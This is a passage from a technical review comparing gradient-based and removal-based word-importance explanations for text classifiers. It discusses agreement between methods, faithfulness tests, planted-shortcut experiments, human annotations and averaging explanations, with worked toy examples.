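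Some pairs of methods agreed much more closely than average. LIME and Partition SHAP reached 0.78 on words. Plain gradients reached 0.68 with one of those two methods. Gradient × input never got above 0.60 with any method, compared with 0.59 for its own shuffled scores.

Negative scores are part of the problem with the adaptive rule because they lower the average that a token's score must exceed. Averaging only the positive scores reduced k to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens and lowered the chance level on words to 0.55 or 0.56. That makes the rule more useful, but a fixed k is still simpler for comparing two methods because both select the same number of items and one chance level applies to both. An adaptive k needs a new chance level for every method and every rule.

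### How the network and its training affect agreement

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) applied the same explanation methods to a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions, and to DistilBERT. They trained both networks on five datasets, explained 500 texts from each dataset and measured agreement between the methods with Kendall's τ. With closely related methods excluded, the average τ was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT.

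The closest comparison of removal with gradients in this study is between LIME and integrated gradients. The first two datasets below contain film reviews, and the other three contain pairs of sentences.

| Dataset | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| MultiNLI | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Quora | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Results from one network don't reliably predict results from another. On IMDb the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 87.2% and 89.0%, but the methods agreed far better on the BiLSTM. The difference between LSTMs and transformers could also explain why Krishna and colleagues found a different pattern from Kamp and colleagues, although the two studies differ in other ways.

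Jukić and colleagues asked whether training could improve agreement. In many networks, the internal vectors for different words become so similar that each one represents the whole sentence more than its own word. During training, they penalized the distance between each word's internal vector and its embedding, a method called tying. On DistilBERT, tying raised the average Pearson correlation between explanation methods from 0.28 to 0.60 on SST-2 and from 0.36 to 0.51 on IMDb. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, changed by no more than 0.02 on any of the four datasets. A second penalty, which spreads the internal vectors apart, helped less on DistilBERT.

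These averages cover only integrated gradients, a related method called DeepLIFT, and a Shapley-style variant of each. Jukić and colleagues left out LIME because it would have taken too much computation, so we don't know whether tying also brings gradients closer to removal. Training with the penalty also produces a different classifier from the one that needed explaining.

Jukić and colleagues also found that the methods agreed less on easy texts than on ambiguous ones. A text was easy if the network classified it correctly after each of the five passes through the training data, and ambiguous if it did so after only two or three of them. When the task was to separate subjective from objective sentences, the average correlation was 0.28 for easy texts and 0.48 for ambiguous ones. They suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its class that the network's score is saturated,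 and small changes hardly affect it. A single average over a dataset can hide this difference, so it makes sense to report agreement separately for confident and borderline predictions.

### Integrated gradients and ablation in recent language models

The evidence so far comes from networks that are small and old by current standards. Im, Oldfield and colleagues used newer ones, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026). They tested integrated gradients against ablation, which means switching off one component at a time. The components were changes to the models' internal activations rather than words in the input, but the arithmetic is the same as for region removal.

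The models read anecdotes and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. In some prompts, the user hinted that the writer was. Im and colleagues trained a small add-on network that adds an edit to the activations at every token. They trained it to make a model given the prompt without the hint predict each word of a fixed response more as if it had seen the hint, or the reverse. The score is how much the edits together close the gap between the two sets of predictions. Integrated gradients divides this amount among the edits, using 16 steps from a baseline of no edits. Ablation sets a single edit to zero and reruns the later layers. Both methods therefore have the same score, units and baseline, which is true in few of the older studies.

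For each response, Im and colleagues took the five edits with the largest integrated gradients scores and five others at random, and calculated Spearman's coefficient over the ten. The median was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. They also ranked the edits by size alone, which gave 0.36 and 0.53. Ranking by size is a more demanding control than a random ranking because it achieves much of the same agreement without using gradients, particularly on DeepSeek.

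Half of the ten edits were chosen for their extreme scores, which favours agreement. When Im and colleagues included every token in ten randomly chosen responses, the correlation was lower. They suspect this is because most tokens have scores close to zero, where noise determines the order. Jukić and colleagues described the same problem with rank correlation, and it is a reason to compare top items separately from the full list.

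RelP, which takes less compute, did much worse, with median correlations of 0.18 and 0.16. It is a version of gradient × input with corrections for normalisation and products. RelP uses the gradient at the point where no edits are present, while ablation starts with all of them in place, so we should expect a large gap between their results if the score changes nonlinearly between those two points.

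Kamp and colleagues think it very unlikely that their network used full stops as evidence, because almost every sentence ends in one. They suggest that the high scores for full stops reflected the approximate location of important words. In Im and colleagues' study of Gemma, many of the highest-scoring edits were also at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Replacing the original model's activations at whitespace tokens with those from the other prompt closed 11.4% of the gap between the predictions, more than doing the same at an equal number of random tokens. Networks can evidently store information at tokens that mean nothing to a reader, so a high score for a full stop is not necessarily a mistake.

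### Whether agreement is a sign of faithfulness

Kamp and colleagues cautiously argue that an explanation is more credible if methods that work differently produce it, just as a scientific finding is more credible if different experiments confirm it. By this reasoning, a method that disagrees with most of the others is more likely to be unfaithful, so they suspect gradient × input and integrated gradients without the multiplication of being unfaithful. Jukić and colleagues also see some value in agreement as one kind of evidence among several, but they acknowledge that using it this way assumes most of the methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify.

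The argument depends on the methods making different mistakes. In the toy review, single-word removal and gradient × input give every word the same score, so every measure of agreement is perfect. Yet both methods miss the two copies of "dull", which together supply half of the classifier's score, because the copies are redundant.

A majority can also be misleading if some of its methods are nearly the same. LIME and KernelSHAP work in much the same way, so when they agree, neither gives much independent confirmation of the other. Kamp and colleagues warn that some methods may agree by design. If their study had used a different selection of six methods, gradient × input might have been in the majority.

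Agreement can be a training target. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers set the amount of disagreement when they train a model. If a model was trained to produce high agreement, that agreement is not independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Disagreement also does not prove that a method is wrong. Removal and integrated gradients give the word "not" different scores, and both are correct for what they measure. This example conflicts with Jukić and colleagues' claim that a trained model can have only one true ranking of its features, so at least one of two conflicting methods must be unfaithful. Neely and colleagues similarly argue that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. They recommend that researchers stop grading methods by agreement.

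In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) faced this difficulty when they compared plain occlusion and integrated gradients with a third kind of evidence. They asked five models which of two films came out earlier, then changed "earlier" to "later". If a model answered both questions correctly, they checked whether each explanation method scored the comparison word significantly higher than irrelevant words in the question. If it did, they treated this as evidence that the explanation was faithful.

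The explanations from integrated gradients matched in 86.3% of cases on the smallest model and 33.8% on RoBERTa-large, while those from occlusion matched in 16.3% and 67.0%. By this standard, integrated gradients is the more faithful method for the small model and occlusion for the large one. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may be unreliable, or that it may be right and the small model relies too heavily on common comparison words. The set-up may also partly explain the results. Both methods used a mask token as the baseline, but the researchers reduced integrated gradients to vector lengths, which have no sign, while occlusion measures a change that can be positive or negative.

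## Testing which explanation reflects the model

When removal and gradients rank the same words differently, researchers can test the rankings in two ways. In a removal test, they delete either the highest-ranked text or everything else and measure how the score changes. In a known-answer test, they arrange the text or the training data so that they know where the evidence is, then check whether an explanation identifies it. Both tests are more direct than running more methods and counting votes, which can't establish which ranking is right. Gradients do better in some studies and removal in others, and much of this conflict comes from the design of the tests.

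### Removing the selected text or keeping only that text

A removal test has five steps.

1. Rank the words with the explanation method and select a fixed share of them, such as the top 20%.
2. Remove the selected words and record how far the score falls. This fall is the comprehensiveness of the selection, and larger is better.
3. Restore the text, remove everything except the selected words, and record the fall again. This fall is the sufficiency, and smaller is better.
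4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same number of randomly chosen words.
5. Average over many texts.

For a selection A, the two measures are

comprehensiveness = S(full text) − S(text without A)

sufficiency = S(full text) − S(A alone)

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, credit a 2020 benchmark called ERASER with making them standard. In the toy review, with zeros as the removal operator, they give these results:

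| Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not good" | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Both copies of "dull" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "Ticket" | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "Not" | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| One "dull" | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows show why it helps to have both measures. One "dull" has a comprehensiveness of zero, but keeping only that word would preserve half of the score. Removing "not" lowers the score by three points, but keeping only "not" would preserve none of the score, because it has no effect without "good".

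If the selected words don't interact with the rest of the text, comprehensiveness is the selection's contribution to the score and sufficiency is the contribution of everything else. Their total is then the full text's score minus an empty text's, which is 4 here. A higher total means that, on balance, the selected words add more to the score with the rest of the text than alone, as "not" does with "good". A lower total means that words outside the selection duplicate their contribution.

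### Why removal tests favour removal methods

A word's removal score is the comprehensiveness of selecting that word alone. So if the test uses the same score and operator, no method can beat one-word removal at picking a single word. This holds for any classifier, so it isn't evidence about which method is better.

The guarantee does not hold for larger selections. In the toy review, integrated gradients ranks "not", "good" and both copies of "dull" highest, and removing these four words lowers the score by 5. One-word removal also ranks "not" and "good" highest, but six words tie for the next two places. Of the 15 pairs that could fill those places, only the two copies of "dull" give the same drop of 5, and the other 14 give a drop of 3. Removal methods still have an advantage, because their scores are based on the model's responses to the kind of damaged text that the test will use.

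One can also optimise the test result directly instead of using an explanation method. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to rank pixels so that an image classifier's output recovers as fast as possible when the top-ranked pixels are restored to a masked image. Their rankings did better on average than those of other methods, as one would expect because the network was trained on the test's own measure.

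A removal test suits someone who wants to know which sentences to cut to get an email past a spam filter, because it measures exactly that. The circularity matters when researchers use the same test to conclude that removal shows what the model "really" relied on and that gradients don't. A gradient may correctly describe how the model responds to small changes and still do badly on the test, which makes only large ones.

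### What random text and a second operator add

Gradient length ranks "ticket", "not", "good" and "cheap" as the top four words in the toy review. Removing them lowers the score from 4 to 2. Removing four randomly chosen words lowers it by 2.06 on average, so this selection is slightly worse than random, which we could not have known from the drop to 2 alone.

The same thing happens with large models. Basu and Chakraborty scored 120 combinations of model, task and measure, using steps of a language model's written reasoning as the units. Raw comprehensiveness disagreed with a verdict based on random controls in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those disagreements only the raw score was favourable. On one sentiment task, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.86, but removing the selected steps did more damage than removing randomly selected steps in only 20% of comparisons.

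Their main experiment is about words, and it uses a form of sufficiency:

retention = (S(A alone) − S(empty text)) / (S(full text) − S(empty text))

They compare this figure with the retention of 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections whose retention is lower than the explanation's. In their example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If that is higher than the retention of 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%. For a single text, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, since their formula gives a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10.

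The second operator is infilling, which replaces the unselected words with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that give away a label. With infilling, the example's retention falls to 0.39 and its win rate to 68%. An operator can make a selection look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the explanation, because deletion leaves a fragment that the model may handle oddly and infilling may introduce new evidence.

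Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using gradients and attention weights to select the top 20% of tokens in each text. Their main experiment didn't include a removal method, so it can't rank removal against gradients. But it does show how much a comparison can depend on whether the test deletes tokens or infills them. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infilling, while the gradient's was 83.7% and 83.4%. Attention therefore looks slightly better than the gradient under deletion and far worse under infilling.

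The direction of the gap also varied. On IMDB's long film reviews, the same model's attention had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infilling. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review leaves very degraded text, while infilling keeps its length. Changing the operator moved attention's win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 model-task pairs.

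With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, a result Basu and Chakraborty call "anti-faithful". Fourteen of these were gradient rankings. The label is too strong for some of them. With 500 texts, an uninformative ranking would usually score within about 2.5 points of 50%, and four of the 18 did. Only two were below 40%. Some rankings did fail completely on individual texts. In a phrase that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient for Llama 3.1 ranked "a" highest, and that selection beat none of the random ones.

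Basu and Chakraborty advise reporting at least two operators and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. When the operators agree, as they did for Qwen's attention on e-SNLI (77.3% and 77.5%), the evidence is stronger but not conclusive, because both operators destroy most of the text and may produce inputs unlike the model's training data.

### Mixed documents and verb agreement

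Poerner and colleagues designed two known-answer tests that keep sentences intact. For the first, they shuffled sentences from test documents and joined them ten at a time into mixed documents. They had a network classify each one, then used each explanation method to find the word most relevant to the prediction. A method earned a point if that word came from a document whose true label matched the prediction. They used two datasets, Yelp reviews labeled positive or negative and newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

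The second test is the singular-or-plural verb task on which they also compared zeros with deletion. In "the link provided by the editor above", the network should rely on "link". A method earned a point if it ranked the subject highest, and the figures below count only sentences where the network predicted correctly. These are the results for the LSTM:

| Method | Mixed Yelp reviews | Mixed newsgroup posts | Verb agreement |
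|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, three words | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Chance accuracy is high on the Yelp reviews because there are only two classes, and the network usually predicts the one that more of the sentences came from. Gradient length did worse on these reviews than choosing a word at random. Poerner and colleagues think this is because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Mixed reviews are especially difficult for an unsigned measure because they usually contain plenty of both.

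Widening the occlusion window helped on the mixed documents and hurt on verb agreement. The amount of evidence probably explains the difference. A mixed review may contain a dozen words of praise, so removing one changes little, but a seven-word window removes several at once. Averaging over windows also gives credit to neighbouring words, but this does little harm because most of them are in the same sentence and would also earn the point.

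In the verb test, an explanation gets the point only if it picks the subject. With seven-word occlusion, seven windows contribute to the subject's score, and six of them also contribute to the score of the word next to it. The two scores are therefore close, and a small effect from another word can reverse their order. Seven-word occlusion did worse than always choosing the last word before the verb, which would have scored 0.66.

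On verb agreement, scores for all four networks fell from at least 0.85 with one-word occlusion to between 0.63 and 0.65 with seven-word occlusion. The gain on mixed documents was less consistent. On Yelp, one-word occlusion scored 0.61 and seven-word occlusion 0.70 on a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns anywhere in the text. Picking a random word scored 0.66, and gradient × input scored 0.86. Poerner and colleagues attribute the success of gradient × input to the network's ReLUs, which are linear for positive inputs, so the gradient is exact there.

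Neither family was generally better. Gradient × input beat one-word occlusion on four of the five networks for Yelp, but one-word occlusion beat gradient × input on all four networks for verbs. LRP was among the most consistent methods. For the LSTM, it scored 0.91 on Yelp and 0.86 on verbs.

Both tests rest on assumptions about where the evidence is, and these can be wrong. A favourable review may contain a critical sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb will be plural. Poerner and colleagues accept that such exceptions make the absolute figures unreliable but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That is true only if the exceptions affect all methods about equally, and a method loses a point whenever it correctly detects that a network used "few".

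### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) removed most of this doubt by adding known shortcuts to the training data. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but that nobody wants the classifier to use. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB learn to largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

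The procedure begins with a real dataset and some new tokens that never occur in it. The researchers insert the tokens at random places in copies of real texts and set each label by a rule, which makes the dataset 20% larger. They used three rules:

- One token determines the label by itself.
- A token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
- Two tokens occur together, and their order determines the label.

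For the rules with two tokens, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label. Otherwise the classifier could have identified planted examples from the presence of a single strange token.

They then trained one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. The first was right at least 99.7% of the time and the second was right 50% of the time, so the first classifier had learned the rule and nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Finally, they measured precision, the share of a method's top one or two tokens that were planted.

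The table gives the precision on IMDB reviews. The removal method is LIME, with 3,000 random removals per text. The alternative baseline for integrated gradients is a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
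| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, other baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient length, which did worse than chance on mixed Yelp reviews, is the best method here for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy than an LSTM's. The test is also easier for an unsigned measure because the planted tokens alone determine the label, so a method that doesn't distinguish support from opposition is at little disadvantage.

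On the LSTM, gradient length scored about 0.5 for both two-token rules, which is the score a method gets if it always finds only one of the two tokens. A method's success at finding a single token therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will find both tokens in a pair.

For BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros have identical precision on every dataset and rule. Layer normalisation is a likely reason, because it undoes the scaling of the embeddings towards zero. The gradients along the path then differ only by a common factor, so averaging them gives the same ranking as using the gradient at the input alone. This is another argument against a baseline of zeros in such models.

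LIME's results depended on how many removals it sampled. For the ordered pair on BERT, its precision was 0.44 with 100 samples, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Replacing words with the unknown-word token generally worked better than replacing them with the mask token, which BERT had not seen while learning the task. Deleting words worked worse on average than either replacement.

The experiment doesn't include one-word occlusion, so it can't settle how that method compares with gradients. The closest evidence is Delaunay's code-word test, in which single-word removal found both words whenever the rule needed both, but did worse when either was enough. None of the three planted rules has interchangeable tokens, so one-word occlusion might have done well on them. The results are also limited because each comes from a single training run, and because a made-up token with a fixed meaning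 is much simpler than most evidence in real text.

### Why studies rank the two families differently

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest early comparison to include plain occlusion. It covers a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, each trained on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. The study measured faithfulness by masking the top 10% of words, then 20%, up to 100%, and recording how far the classifier's performance fell. Gradient methods did best, and occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values were considerably less faithful.

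Their overall ranking also favours gradients, but it averages five measures, which include agreement with human annotators and how well the explanation predicts the model's confidence, as well as faithfulness. On BERT, gradient length averaged 0.78 for sentence pairs, 0.69 for film reviews and 0.70 for tweets, while occlusion averaged 0.52, 0.32 and 0.56. Random scores averaged 0.52 on the film reviews, well above occlusion.

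Atanasova and colleagues computed gradient × input by multiplying each number in a word's embedding by its slope, then reduced the products to one score in two ways. Taking the L2 norm of the products gave some of the best results in the study, while averaging them gave some of the worst, at 0.36, 0.43 and 0.31 on BERT. The researchers suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences. But the average is the dot product divided by the number of dimensions, which is the same for every word, so it ranks the words in the same order as the dot product does. The poor results therefore apply to gradient × input as most researchers define it, and the method's trouble with layer normalisation is at least as plausible an explanation.

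Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found the opposite order. They first trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on masked text so that it would no longer be an unfamiliar kind of input, as Hase and colleagues had done with cut text. In each training batch, they left half of the examples intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. This didn't reduce accuracy on any of 16 datasets. In a statistical test of the network's internal activations, masked texts also no longer stood out as unusual, except on a few datasets at 100% masking.

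The test masks the most important tokens, recomputes the explanation for the remaining ones, and repeats until every token is masked. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, so a negative score means the explanation did worse than random. The table shows average scores on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and on the artificial dataset bAbI-2. "Unsigned" means that tokens were ranked by the absolute value of their importance.

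| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| One-word occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| One-word occlusion, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Occlusion clearly does best on SST-2. Madsen and colleagues say this is expected, because occlusion benefits from the masking that the network has learned to handle. The circularity problem also applies here, since the explanation and the test mask tokens in the same way. The method in the last row goes further and searches for the masking order that does best on the test.

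The sign accounts for most of occlusion's lead over gradient length. Without it, occlusion drops from 51.6 to 16.6 on SST-2, not far above gradient length, and the two score the same on bAbI-2. A signed ranking can remove all the praise from a favourable review and leave the criticism, which pushes the classifier toward the wrong label, whereas an unsigned ranking removes both. Comparing signed occlusion with gradient length therefore tests the effect of the sign together with the effect of the method. Of the signed methods, occlusion and integrated gradients score the same on bAbI-2, but occlusion scores much higher on SST-2.

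Several design differences can explain why Atanasova and colleagues found occlusion so much weaker. Their classifiers weren't trained on heavily masked text. Their occlusion replaced words with zeros, while their test replaced them with mask tokens. They also ranked the words only once, before any masking, which misses redundant evidence. Madsen and colleagues recompute the drops after masking, so once one copy of "dull" is gone, the drop for the other is 2 instead of 0. We don't know how much each difference matters, because neither study varied them one at a time. Madsen and colleagues also didn't run their test on normally trained models, where they consider it invalid, so their results don't carry over to a deployed classifier that wasn't trained on masked text.

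A smaller comparison from 2026 suggests that text length also matters. In an appendix, Basu and Chakraborty tested LIME, integrated gradients and plain gradients on BERT. On SST-2, LIME had a sufficiency score of 0.617 and the plain gradient 0.394, where higher is better. On IMDB's much longer reviews, the plain gradient scored 0.519 and LIME only 0.182. Like LIME, integrated gradients scored above the plain gradient on SST-2 (0.492) and below it on IMDB (0.149), so the results don't divide neatly between gradient and removal methods. LIME may have sampled too few removals for the long reviews, as it did with 100 samples in the planted-shortcut test. On the other three datasets, no method's selections were significantly better than random for any text.

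### Why agreement with people is not a test of faithfulness

Researchers often compare explanations with words that people have marked as important. This comparison is easy to run, but it measures how plausible an explanation looks to people, not whether it reflects the model. Poerner and colleagues give an example from a collection of newsgroup posts in which the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network can learn to associate the name with that topic. One of their explanations marked the name as relevant but the human annotator had not, so a correct explanation would have received a lower score.

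Basu and Chakraborty looked for a link between the two qualities in three language models on e-SNLI. For each text, they measured an explanation's overlap with the human annotations and its win rate against random selections. The correlations between the two measures were all between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a correlation below about 0.14, but even that would be too weak to justify using one measure in place of the other.

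Human annotations also depend on the instructions annotators receive, so they are not a fixed standard. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) paid online workers to mark the important words in 100 film-review sentences and varied only the instructions. Workers marked 21% of the words when told to choose those whose removal would make them less confident of the reviewer's opinion, and 45% when the instructions included examples with long phrases marked.

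Chiang and Lee then compared each set of annotations with explanations of a BERT classifier, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the instruction about removing words, integrated gradients agreed best with people, at 0.47, ahead of gradient length at 0.42. When the workers were instead asked to extract the parts "critical for predicting" the sentiment, gradient length stayed at 0.42 and integrated gradients fell to 0.35. The classifier and its explanations were the same in both cases, so the change in which method looked better came only from the wording of the task.

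Occlusion agreed with people less than all three gradient methods did under every instruction, with a κ between 0.26 and 0.34. Its κ was only 0.34 even when the workers had to imagine removing each word, which is close to what occlusion does. This lower agreement doesn't make occlusion less faithful, because a person who imagines a review without the word "gorgeous" thinks about what the remaining words mean, while BERT's score depends on how it handles a mask token in that position.

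## Combining the two methods in practice

Running both methods helps only if there is a plan for handling cases where they disagree. Most of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues asked had either a personal rule of thumb or no plan at all. A workable plan is to cover the whole text using little compute, then do further runs where the results are important or unclear.

### A working order and its cost

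1. State the question, then fix the class, score, units, removal operator and baseline. "Why did the classifier call this review negative?" is about contribution. "Could a small change of wording alter the label?" is about sensitivity.
2. Run the classifier on the full text and compute the gradient for every word with one backward pass. Keep both the gradient length and gradient × input.
3. Remove each sentence in turn, whatever its gradients.
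4. In the sentences with the largest drops, remove one word at a time.
5. Note which regions both methods select, which only one selects and which neither selects, and test each group as described below.
6. Report both sets of scores side by side.

For a text of 400 words in 20 equal sentences, the combined method takes one run on the original text, 20 runs with a sentence removed, and 60 runs with a word removed from one of the top three sentences. That makes 81 runs, plus one backward pass that takes about as much computation as two more runs. Removing all 400 words one at a time would take 401 runs. At the speeds Delaunay measured, 81 runs take about two seconds on the smallest decision model and just under three minutes on the largest.

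The follow-up tests add 81 runs: 50 random controls, 20 runs to put words back into one sentence, 10 word swaps and 1 run without all the unselected text. This brings the total to 162, which is still only 40% of the runs needed to remove each word.

It is safe to use gradients to add regions to the list for removal testing, but not to drop regions from it. Testing only the sentences with steep gradients would save more computation, but in the toy review it would skip the "dull" sentence, whose gradients are all zero although it supplies half of the score. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, which displays explanations of language models, points out that a zero gradient is ambiguous. The word may be irrelevant or the score may be saturated, and the gradient alone can't distinguish the two.

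### Following up the four outcomes

Here, a method selects a region if it ranks the region in its top k, with k fixed in advance. Both methods select "not good" in the toy review. Removing it lowers the score by 3, and its two words have the steepest gradients after "ticket". The next step is a random control, which compares this drop with the effect of removing other stretches of the same length. Of the six two-word stretches that don't overlap "not good", removing five leaves the score unchanged and removing "was cheap" raises it by 1, so "not good" stands out. The control leaves out overlapping stretches because they would blur the comparison in such a short text. For example, removing "good. Dull" also lowers the score by 3.

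Only removal selects the "dull" sentence. Removing any one of its four words alone doesn't lower the score, so single-word removal can't show which words cause the drop. Taking out the whole sentence and putting back one word at a time takes fewer tests than removing every pair of words, since a twenty-word sentence has 190 pairs. Without the sentence, the score is 2. Putting back "script" or "ending" leaves it at 2, and putting back either "dull" restores it to 4.

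The same pair of tests distinguishes redundancy from words that work only in combination:

| Word | Region taken out | Drop when only this word is removed | Rise when only this word is put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not | "Not good" | 3 | 0 |
| good | "Not good" | 3 | 0 |
| Dull | "Dull script, dull ending" | 0 | 2 |
| dull | "Dull script, dull ending" | 0 | 2 |
| cheap | "Ticket was cheap" | −1 | −1 |

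The two figures for "cheap" are the same because the word doesn't interact with the rest of its sentence. Both tests can still fail on the same sentence. If a sentence contained "not good" twice and one copy was enough for the prediction, both figures would be zero for all four words, and one would have to put back whole phrases to see their effect.

Repeating the removal with a second operator, such as replacing the sentence with a neutral one, checks whether the gap itself caused the drop. If the drop disappears, the claim that the sentence mattered was too strong.

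Only the gradient selects "ticket". Removing the word again would teach us nothing, so the follow-up is to replace it with other words that make sense there, such as "seat" or "popcorn". The gradient gives a rough forecast for any replacement:

estimated change = g · (e_new − e_old)

where g is the gradient at "ticket" and the two e's are the embeddings of the new and old words. A replacement whose embedding lies 0.4 further along the steep direction moves the score by 5 × 0.4 = 2, from 4 to 6. One that lies 0.4 the other way takes it down to 2. One can compute this estimate for the whole vocabulary without running the classifier again, then run it on the most promising plausible words. The runs are necessary because the estimate is exact in the toy but not in a real network, where a different word is a large change. If no plausible word moves the score, the sensitivity exists but has little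 consequence for ordinary text.

The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial gives an example of such a swap. A small sentiment classifier labelled a comment on an actress's performance as negative. Gradient length and integrated gradients gave "actress" and "her" noticeable weight, while LIME gave both words slightly negative scores. Changing them to "actor" and "his" hardly affected the prediction or its confidence, so the actress's gender made little difference in this sentence. The swap doesn't show which method scored "actress" correctly, because "actor" may contribute just as much. One sentence also can't show that a classifier is unbiased; that would take the same swap in many reviews.

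Text that neither method selects can still contain redundant evidence. If someone skips the sentence removals and scores only single words, one-word removal and gradient × input both give zero to every word except "not", "good" and "cheap". Removing the other six words together lowers the score by 2, so at least some of them matter. The equivalent test for the 400-word text removes all 17 sentences outside the top three in one run. If the score drops a lot, the explanation is missing evidence, and putting the sentences back one at a time helps to locate it.

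This test removes more text than any other, so it is the most likely to make the classifier's output unreliable, and repeating it with a second removal operator is especially useful. A drop of zero is reassuring but not conclusive, because evidence for and against the class in the removed text may have cancelled out.

### Averaging the scores

A simpler approach is to merge the two explanations into one. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) proposes two ways to do this. AGG-Mean scales each explanation so that its scores add up to 1, then takes the average. AGG-Var also divides each score by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, which lowers the scores of features the methods disagree on.

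Their argument for averaging assumes that a single true explanation exists. If the error of a method is its squared distance from that truth, then

average error of the methods = error of their average + average squared distance of the methods from their average

Suppose the true score of a word is 3 and two methods give it scores of 3 and 1. Their squared errors are 0 and 4, with a mean of 2. Averaging the two scores gives 2, which has a squared error of 1. This is lower than the mean error of the two methods, but in this case higher than the error of the better one. Averaging doesn't reduce the error when both methods give the same score.

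The two methods probably don't estimate the same true value. Averaging the removal and integrated gradients scores for "not" gives 2.25, which is neither the effect of removing the word nor its share of the total.

In Rieger and Hansen's experiments, combining explanations worked better than the proof guarantees. They tested five image classifiers by removing the segments that each explanation ranked highest and measuring how fast the output fell. On ResNet101, AGG-Var scored 81.2, compared with 77.8 for the best single method. On ResNet50, AGG-Var led by only 0.1, and AGG-Mean tied with the best single method. However, they averaged only methods that propagate a signal back through the network, leaving out LIME, the only removal-based method in the comparison.

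Averaged explanations were also harder to manipulate. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that its explanation resembles another image's while the label stays the same. In a test on 100 images, such attacks raised the explanation's correlation with the attacker's target by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for AGG-Mean. The evidence that averaging helps against attacks is experimental. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) describes this advantage as proven, but the proof concerns only the error.

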